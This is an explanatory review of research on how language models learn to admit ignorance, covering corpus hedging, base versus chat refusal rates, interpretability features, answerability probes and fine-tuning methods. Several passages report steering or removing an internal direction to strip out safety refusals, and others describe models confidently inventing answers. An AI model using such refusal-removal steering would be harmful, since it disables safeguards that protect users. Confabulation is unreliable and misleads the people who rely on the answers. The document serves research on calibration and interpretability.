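The nearest available counts are of hedges and expressions of certainty, not of "I don't know" itself. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) searched text from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, which is part of the Pile, an open pretraining corpus. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. The hedges "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, with 436 occurrences per million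 words compared with 222 in questions.

The reason is that people often use such phrases for purposes other than reporting confidence. When Zhou and colleagues classified a sample by hand, they found people asking questions using "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering using "I think" to make an instruction or correction more polite. Even "100%" was a poor sign of certainty. Of 100 sampled uses, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

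Models seem to have learned these habits. Zhou and colleagues added 50 different phrases to trivia questions and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the answer. On one set of questions, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Averaged over four sets, accuracy was 40% after expressions of certainty and 47% after hedges. If the phrases' literal meaning had driven the effect, accuracy should have been higher after expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was mimicking the way people use the phrases. The corpus counts fit this explanation but do not establish it, since the study did not train models on text with different habits. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which got 79% right after phrases like "I'm certain" and 82% after hedges.

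The wording of early models' uncertainty also suggests that they drew on general writing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) lists 16 typical sentences of uncertainty taken from the answers of GPT-3 and its post-trained successor InstructGPT. Fourteen are impersonal, such as "The answer is unknown" and "There is no scientific evidence", and only "We do not know" and "I'm not sure" mention a speaker. Articles and textbooks contain many impersonal statements like these that a model could copy. But the questions came from a collection that includes many with no agreed answer, so impersonal replies were often appropriate.

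### Tracing a stated confidence to training text

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to identify the training texts behind a model's statement of confidence. They mainly used the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. A model answered a question and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's response to it. They estimated each text's influence by comparing its gradient, the direction in which training on it would adjust the model, with the gradient for the exchange about confidence. The more closely the two gradients agreed, the higher the text's influence score.

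Xia and colleagues then compared every text about the subject with every text about confidence. In OLMo2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, the subject texts won about 44% of the comparisons, so texts that were only about confidence won more often. In two smaller models, OLMo2-7B and OLMo-7B, the subject texts won about 59% and 54%. The researchers conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

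This suggests that the models copied wording, but the differences are moderate and vary between models. The search matched words, not meanings, so it could have missed relevant texts. When Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation, the result for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that the scores mostly reflect the rest of the exchange, including the request for a probability, and do little to explain why the model stated 0.9 for one answer and 0.5 for another.

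### Base models use the phrases at the wrong times

A more direct test is to compare how often a base model expresses ignorance when it has the relevant knowledge and when it doesn't. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The training text contained many phrases for not knowing but no chatbot transcripts.

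The researchers first tested whether the model's perplexity differed between real and invented history. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. It averaged 31 for descriptions of real events and 75 for invented ones. It was highest, at 133, when a real event had a false detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Some of this difference may come from familiar phrasing. A phrase about a general marching out of Longxi, taken from a real event, occurred 40 times in the training text, while a phrase about attacking the Arab Empire, taken from an invented event, never occurred.

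In its own writing, however, the model used phrases of ignorance in 8.3% of samples for familiar kinds of question and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to court etiquette. An official in the old texts would often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned to use the phrase in the situations where officials used it, and those situations had little to do with ignorance. The comparison uses seven snapshots of a single training run, so the researchers treat the reversal as suggestive.

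They also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models. None expressed ignorance significantly more often about unfamiliar matters than about familiar ones. The Japanese models, which were trained on Wikipedia and other web pages, almost never expressed ignorance. The largest GPT-2 model completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to say "I don't know" does not arise from language modelling alone. This conclusion is broad for a study that used models with at most 1.56 billion parameters, keyword searches and, for GPT-2, only 30 questions. The perplexity figures also describe how the models processed a prompt and don't show whether they could have answered a question about it.

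*Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, found a similar result for bigger models, using more than 6,600 unanswerable questions and a similar number of answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions were about invented things ("What is the capital city of Eprurg?"), some had false premises, and others were ordinary search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word. The base version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones. The chat version declined 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable search queries was almost the same as the base version's.

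| Model | Familiar or answerable | Unfamiliar or unanswerable | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318M | 8.3% | 3.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.56B | 2.7% | 4.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-2 base, 7B | 7.1% | 7.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-2 chat, 7B | 10.1% | 25.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-2 base, 13B | 6.7% | 7.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-2 chat, 13B | 13.4% | 30.9% | Liu and colleagues |

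The two studies counted different phrases, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The base models could evidently produce phrases that decline to answer, but they did so about equally often whether or not a question had an answer. A clear difference appeared only after post-training. Liu and colleagues also searched for keywords, including words of apology and denial, so some of the base models' apparent refusals may have been ordinary sentences containing those keywords.

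### Base models refuse harmful requests at the right times

Safety refusals follow a different pattern. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 study posted on the Alignment Forum, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and only 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The base models could therefore word a refusal and were much more likely to give one when a request was harmful, although they refused harmful requests less often than the chat versions did.

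The contrast with knowledge refusals probably arises because the wording of a request for help with a crime shows that it is harmful. People turn down such requests in stories, forums and workplaces, so a model can learn from text alone when a refusal is likely to follow. But a question about the capital of an obscure district doesn't show whether a particular model has learned the answer, and nobody who wrote the training text could have written about that.

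One of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt sentences. Kissane and colleagues made it refuse more often with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. When they took the pattern from the base model itself, the model often replied that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. These "incompetent refusals", as they call them, resemble admissions of ignorance, but the researchers produced them with a pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

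The role described in the prompt also strongly affects how often a base model refuses. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful requests in a plain exchange between "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, again often saying that it was unable to comply. One reader of the study remarked that assistants in ordinary text often refuse such instructions. Another said that a model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". Without a figure for harmless requests under the longer prompt, we can't tell whether Pythia had become more selective or refused everything.

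### Chatbot refusals in newer training text

The other two models in the study, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like those of a chat model. Removing a single pattern of activity, which the researchers had identified from harmful and harmless requests, almost eliminated refusals in these two base models, as it did in their chat versions. It did not work in the base LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the newer training text included ChatGPT's replies. They say they have not shown this, and LLaMA 1 was also a less capable model.

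Readers of the study suggested other explanations. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and had added examples of instructions with responses, so the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Filtering could encourage refusals, even though it adds none to the text, because it removes passages in which someone complies with a harmful request.

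Some developers now deliberately put refusals into pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant politely declines a request and explains why. To make the data more varied, the conversations often use personal names or roles such as student and teacher in place of the labels "User" and "Assistant". A base model trained on this text has already learned from examples of an assistant refusing, so its refusals are no longer good evidence of what it could have learned from ordinary human writing.

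These findings concern safety refusals, but transcripts that contain them may well contain knowledge refusals too. A newer base model could learn from such transcripts that an AI assistant answers certain kinds of question with "I don't have information about that person". It would be right to copy the refusal when hardly any chatbot could answer the question, such as what a user ate for breakfast. If the question is about an obscure footballer, though, the copied refusal would reflect gaps in the earlier chatbot's knowledge, which may differ from the newer model's own.

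To learn what it doesn't know, a model needs a training signal that depends on its own mistakes. *I Don't Know* (2024) builds one into the pretraining objective. The researchers added a special token that stands for "I don't know" and continued training on ordinary text, without labels or prepared questions. When the model was uncertain of the next token, the new objective encouraged it to move some probability to the special token. Where that token became likely therefore depended on what this particular model failed to predict, even though the text wasn't tailored to it.

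## How models register whether a name or topic is familiar

The base models described so far produced "I don't know" about as often for questions that had an answer as for questions that had none. Their internal activity could still have differed between the two cases. Ferrando and colleagues found such a difference in the base version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

### Features for known and unknown names

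The researchers took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested which facts about them the models could supply. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. The labels therefore describe what the model could recall, although that surely overlaps with how famous a name is.

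A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each token after each layer is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that approximates this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which the tool learns from the model's activity on ordinary text. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues recorded how often it was active on the last token of a name. The score of a feature for unknown names is

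score = (share of unknown names with the feature active) − (share of known names with the feature active)

The researchers scored each feature separately on the four kinds of name and ranked it by its lowest score. For example, a feature that is active on 90% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 for songs, but if it scores only 0.3 for cities, its overall score is 0.3. The researchers also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the model with 2 billion parameters.

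The top feature for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top feature for known names was active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often.

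### The same features in the chat model

To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer, and steered it by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name, and the model also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

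These additions were about twice as large as the model's normal activity at those layers, so they might have disrupted the model in ways that ordinary prompts do not. A second experiment avoids this problem by only removing activity. The researchers altered every part of the model that writes to its shared activity so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then refused far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

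The removal experiment showed that the chat model's refusals depended on a direction found in the base model. This supports the researchers' inference that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning linked that mechanism to refusal.

The features may also be useful in a base model because they help regulate whether it retrieves a fact, which matters for predicting text even when refusals aren't needed. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early components combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later components called attention heads move the relevant fact from that token to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

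The connection to the model's explicit statements about its knowledge was weaker. When the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted its answers only slightly in the expected direction.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a different kind of feature in Gemma 2B's chat version, one that gave some warning of the model's mistakes. They set aside the questions the model declined and compared its internal activity just before right and wrong answers. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, the same feature was active on statements that information was missing, such as "His condition was not disclosed" and a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

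### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced how signals of this kind combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and estimated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the real model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

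For the question about Michael Batkin's sport, one set of features pushed the model to name a sport. A stronger set, which the researchers call "can't answer" features, pushed it to begin an apology. These features are active when the assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information. They received direct input from features that are active on almost any exchange between a human and an assistant, so the model refuses by default. Unknown-name features added to the push toward refusal. These unknown-name features responded to the parts of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model also treats a name as unfamiliar by default.

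Other features can suppress this refusal. When the model was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". If dialogue formatting switches the refusal on, that would explain why the model guessed a sport for Batkin when the prompt lacked that formatting.

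Most of the interventions were consistent with this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

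### A familiar name without the fact

The circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, it answered that it did not know.

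In the Batson prompt, two unknown-name features were active and no known-answer features were. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model invented an answer, and the effect grew with stronger activation. In the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer and known-entity features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

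Familiarity with a name is therefore enough to prevent a refusal, at least in this case. It is often a reasonable guide to whether a model can answer, because a model trained on a lot of text about a person has usually learned more facts about them. But the Karpathy question required a particular kind of fact, and recognising his name did not mean the model could supply it.

Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether to call this self-knowledge. They write that, beyond telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones, the model may be "simply making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know". A librarian could similarly guess what an unread encyclopedia contains from how famous each person was. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that recognising names does not imply other forms of self-knowledge.

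### Models that answer by default

Other models may try to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. Every refusal came on a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of these questions named a year. Of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it got about two-thirds wrong and refused none. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony.

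Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found several that marked upcoming refusals, including one for the opening word "As", which usually began the phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". No comparable feature marked upcoming false answers, and the model's internal activity for these resembled its activity for ordinary attempts to answer. In this model, then, answering appears to be the default, with refusal requiring a special signal. A question's date accounted for much of that signal, but not all. Among questions about recent events, the model's activity predicted refusals 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best prediction from the question's text and category.

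Steering affected the opening words of replies more than the model's knowledge. Kazei changed the model's internal activity to push it towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At a fairly strong setting, 97% of replies began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one because the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal activity, produced about the same share of refusals. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into false answers, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct.

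Kazei attributes the choice of default to post-training. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B had about the same overall accuracy, but Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen refused about a third. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare different post-training on the same base model. Kazei also follows the earlier work in counting Gemma 2 among the models that refuse by default. But removing the unknown-name direction would reduce refusals whichever default Gemma 2 has, so the experiment does not establish which one it is.

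### From familiar names to particular facts

To work for the Karpathy question, a signal would have to cover the requested fact as well as the name. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for such a signal in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 names in their data. Ferrando and colleagues had labelled whole names, so a name counted as known if the model got two facts right, even if it got others wrong.

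The researchers gave the models unfinished statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and measured how highly each model ranked the tokens of the correct answer. They counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the 500 most probable than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. They then trained a probe to tell known facts from forgotten ones before the model had produced any of the answer. The probe was a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.

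On new examples from Gemma 2 2B, the probe was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label, and its AUROC was 0.90. The test is easier than it sounds, because it counts a fact as known even if the correct token ranks 400th and the model would almost never produce it. So the probe separates facts that have left some trace in the model from facts that seem to have left none. Some of its accuracy could also come from learning that models usually know some kinds of fact, such as release years, better than others.

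The signal's accuracy fell only to 79% when the researchers put an unrelated sentence before the prompt, but it fell to 65% when they instead added other facts about the same name. A signal that reliably reflected the model's knowledge should not weaken so much when the prompt supplies relevant information.

Tamoyan and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of base models whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. They found no useful signal in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gains over the baseline grew with model size. The signal is therefore emergent in both senses, because nobody trained for it directly and it appeared only above a certain size. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining.

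The evidence on timing comes from a small effect. At the end of training, the probe for this model was right 83% of the time, but always choosing the more common label would have been right 80% of the time. Its AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the signal exists, because favouring the more common label does not raise a probe's AUROC. Tamoyan and colleagues say it is unknown how next-token prediction produces the signal. The attention results in Gemma 2 suggest that detecting whether there is a relevant fact to retrieve may improve a model's predictions.

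A probe may also predict correctness by detecting how hard a question is for models in general. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of models for local devices, tested probes on a model's activity before it answered against a separate classifier that used only the question's text. The text classifier predicted correctness fairly well on a set of reasoning tasks, with an AUROC of 0.74, but hardly better than chance on medical questions, at 0.53. The internal probe did better on every task, which suggests that the activity contains information about what the particular model knows. But the text classifier was a different model, and it may have done worse on medical questions partly because it had less medical knowledge.

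Kazei made a similar comparison on PopQA, a set of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, predictions of whether its answers would be right were 24.9 percentage points more accurate when based on the model's internal activity than the best predictions based on the question alone. The advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests that post-training caused it, because Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The two families also differ in pretraining, which could account for some of the gap.

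Llama kept most of its advantage when Kazei applied a probe trained on one set of questions to another, but Qwen and Gemma did not. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) notes an earlier finding that such probes carry over between similar tasks but fail on very different ones. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single, general sense of what it knows.

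### Signals that a question has no answer

A model can also register that a question is too ambiguous to answer as it stands. Itai and colleagues describe work by Zhang and co-workers in which a very small number of a model's neurons indicated whether a question was ambiguous. Changing the activity of these neurons made the model more likely to abstain, for instance by asking for clarification.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied questions about a supplied passage that might not contain the answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted a model's average activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones, then kept the resulting direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". A score along this direction identified 84% of unanswerable questions with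 Llama-3-8B and 82% with Gemma-3-12B, and it generalized to new datasets much better than an ordinary trained classifier.

Adding the direction at the strongest setting made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones, so it controls abstention whether or not an answer is available. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the direction for its effect on the reply. The experiment is weaker evidence that the direction represents the models' recognition that the passage lacks the answer.

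*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates this recognition from confidence in an answer. It compares questions a model answered correctly, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. Across five chat models, confidence separated right answers from the other two groups but barely distinguished wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability grouped the wrong answers with the right ones, so it could identify a question nobody can answer but was little help in detecting when the model lacked a fact others know.

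Wagner also tested how much of the signal came from wording. The first set of questions, SelfAware, takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. The second, CREPE, contains questions posted on Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The table gives the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and sound questions from those with false assumptions in CREPE.

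| Source of the prediction | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question, without the model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe on internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

A near-perfect result on SelfAware is weak evidence by itself, because a count of the words in each question scores 0.87. On CREPE, where the two kinds of question are worded much more alike, the internal signal was only moderately accurate but still better than the alternatives in the table. Probes trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the signal does not depend entirely on one dataset's wording.

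When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about nonexistent countries, however, low confidence alone identified these questions with an AUROC of 0.90. Tests that use made-up names may therefore overstate how well ordinary confidence identifies unanswerable questions about real things.

### When the signal does not lead to a refusal

A model may register a problem with a question and answer it anyway. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) used mathematics and programming questions that cannot have a valid answer, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or for a text operation on a number. In chat models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in activation space separated these questions from answerable ones before the reply began, yet the models often answered them.

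Du and Hu attribute this to a missing connection between recognising the problem and declining to answer. The direction for impossible questions was almost unrelated to the one for safety refusals. Steering along the impossible-question direction made models more or less likely to point out that a question was invalid, while steering along random directions did not, so a strong enough signal could influence replies. They also compared base and chat models and found that the two directions were already almost unrelated at the end of pretraining and that later training had not aligned them.

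*Two Refusals or One?* found a similar separation between safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge in a Llama model. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.049. Removing the safety direction reduced safety refusals from 98% to 16% but left knowledge refusals about as common as before. Son and colleagues measured a high similarity instead, but they had selected clear cases, so their directions may largely reflect the act of declining, which both kinds of refusal share. Differences in models and prompts could also contribute to the conflicting results.

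The same study shows that a probe's accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe identified the knowledge-related prompts with 100% accuracy on held-out examples, yet removing the corresponding direction had little effect on the model's refusals. In Gemma 2, by contrast, removing the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals.

The signal may also be too weak to change a reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* examined reasoning models at the point where they stopped working on an unanswerable problem. Models that then invented an answer were less confident in abstaining than those that declined. They may have registered only weakly that the problem was unanswerable, so a missing connection between the signal and refusal may not fully explain the invented answers.

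A separate program can sometimes use a signal that the model doesn't use. When Wagner told a model to check the assumptions behind each question, it challenged sound and false assumptions alike. When Wagner gave this instruction only if the internal probe indicated a problem, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

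## How example answers teach a model to admit ignorance

When a model registers that a name is unfamiliar and answers anyway, supervised fine-tuning can supply the missing connection. Developers give the model questions with example replies, and some of those replies are "I don't know". The phrase has to go with the questions that this particular model cannot answer, so the developers must first find out which those are. The basic procedure has four steps:

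1. Ask the model many questions whose answers the developers know.
2. Compare its replies with the correct answers.
3. Keep the correct answer as the example reply where the model was right, and write "I don't know" where it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the model's own mistakes now determine where the phrase appears.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for teaching a model to admit ignorance through example answers. Its main variant kept the correct answer in every example and added a question about whether the model was sure. The example reply ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly before this training and "I am unsure" if it had not. Another variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

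The refusal rates, which seem to come from the replacement variant, were very high on unanswerable questions. LLaMA-7B declined 99.18% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 20.55% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 2.02% before any fine-tuning. It declined 96.62% of questions with false premises, compared with 18.35% after ordinary fine-tuning. The prompts told the comparison models that they could refuse. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

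Zhang and colleagues also found that the labels can be made without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". In eight of twelve comparisons, the resulting models were better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones than models trained on labels from the answer key. Developers can therefore use the variation in a model's answers to decide which example answers should admit ignorance.

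Meta used a similar procedure for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took a passage from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They sampled Llama 3's answers without the passage and had the model judge whether each answer was correct and informative. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the example reply. Because the questions came from the pretraining text, the refusals cover facts that the model had been trained on but could not recall.

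### When the example answers contain unknown facts

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess instead of admitting ignorance. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training question about when John Estes was born, with the answer "1987". A model that has learned nothing about Estes has no basis for that answer, but it can still learn to give a plausible year when asked when an unknown person was born.

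In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

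The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training made almost no difference. They did harm when training continued until the model reproduced every example. Across the runs, a simple equation predicted test accuracy well:

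accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy for a model that has learned only the known half and 36.4% for one that has learned both halves. The pattern also held for seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the effects were less than half as large. So learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

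Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. That can't fully explain why, after long training on unknown facts alone, the model got only 55.8% right on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. A habit of guessing on unfamiliar questions should not make the model fail on familiar ones. The model may also be recalling less. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites an explanation by Kaplan and co-workers that new facts interfere with stored ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and co-workers that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

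Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of the harm from training on unknown facts by replacing the answers to them with "I don't know". Half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is 36% of all questions right, 22% wrong and 41% declined, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Right answers therefore fell by about 7 points and wrong ones by about 35. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced right answers by about 18 points. Longer training did not change the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

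### Unfamiliar examples set the default reply

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how a small set of examples could affect replies to so many other questions. A model has little to help it learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions are usually like. For supervised fine-tuning, the best such "blind guess" is the distribution P that minimises

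Σ −log P(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples and sᵢ is the reply in each. The solution is simply the mix of replies in those examples. If 80% of them say "I don't know", the blind guess gives that reply a probability of 80%. Kang and colleagues propose that the model falls back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

One experiment tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C. When all the answers in the training set were spread evenly, the probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter.

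A second experiment used trivia questions and three training sets. The first set gave the correct answer to every question. The second answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third used the phrase equally often but without regard to familiarity. After training on the first set, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. After training on the second, it instead said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. After training on the third, it used the phrase about equally often regardless of familiarity.

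The third result is direct evidence that copying the phrase "I don't know" is not enough. Both models had seen the phrase equally often, but only the model whose examples matched what it didn't know learned to use the phrase selectively. This result also fits the behaviour of the base models that said they didn't know at the wrong times.

### The ordinary answers matter too

Becker and colleagues applied the same lesson to full-length replies, which usually mix facts a model can recall with facts it can't. Their method for this "knowledge-aligned fine-tuning", Recall Rewrite, breaks each example reply into separate claims and has another model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. The other model then rewrites the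 reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 rewritten examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the original replies. In the biographies it did write, evidence supported 56% of the claims, up from 36%. The model became more reliable largely by writing less, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

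A further experiment separated the effect of the refusals from that of the ordinary replies. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. They varied only the share of factual claims in the ordinary replies that were known.

| Known share of factual claims in training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Supported claims in the rest |
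|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same number of refusal examples thus led to very different numbers of refusals. The explanation by Kang and colleagues would account for this. When the ordinary answers contain only known claims, the model learns how to reply to unfamiliar questions mainly from the refusals, but unknown claims in those answers teach it to reply with confident detail. The replies also differed somewhat in length, and the experiment used one base model and one dataset, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

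### Whether the habit carries over to new subjects

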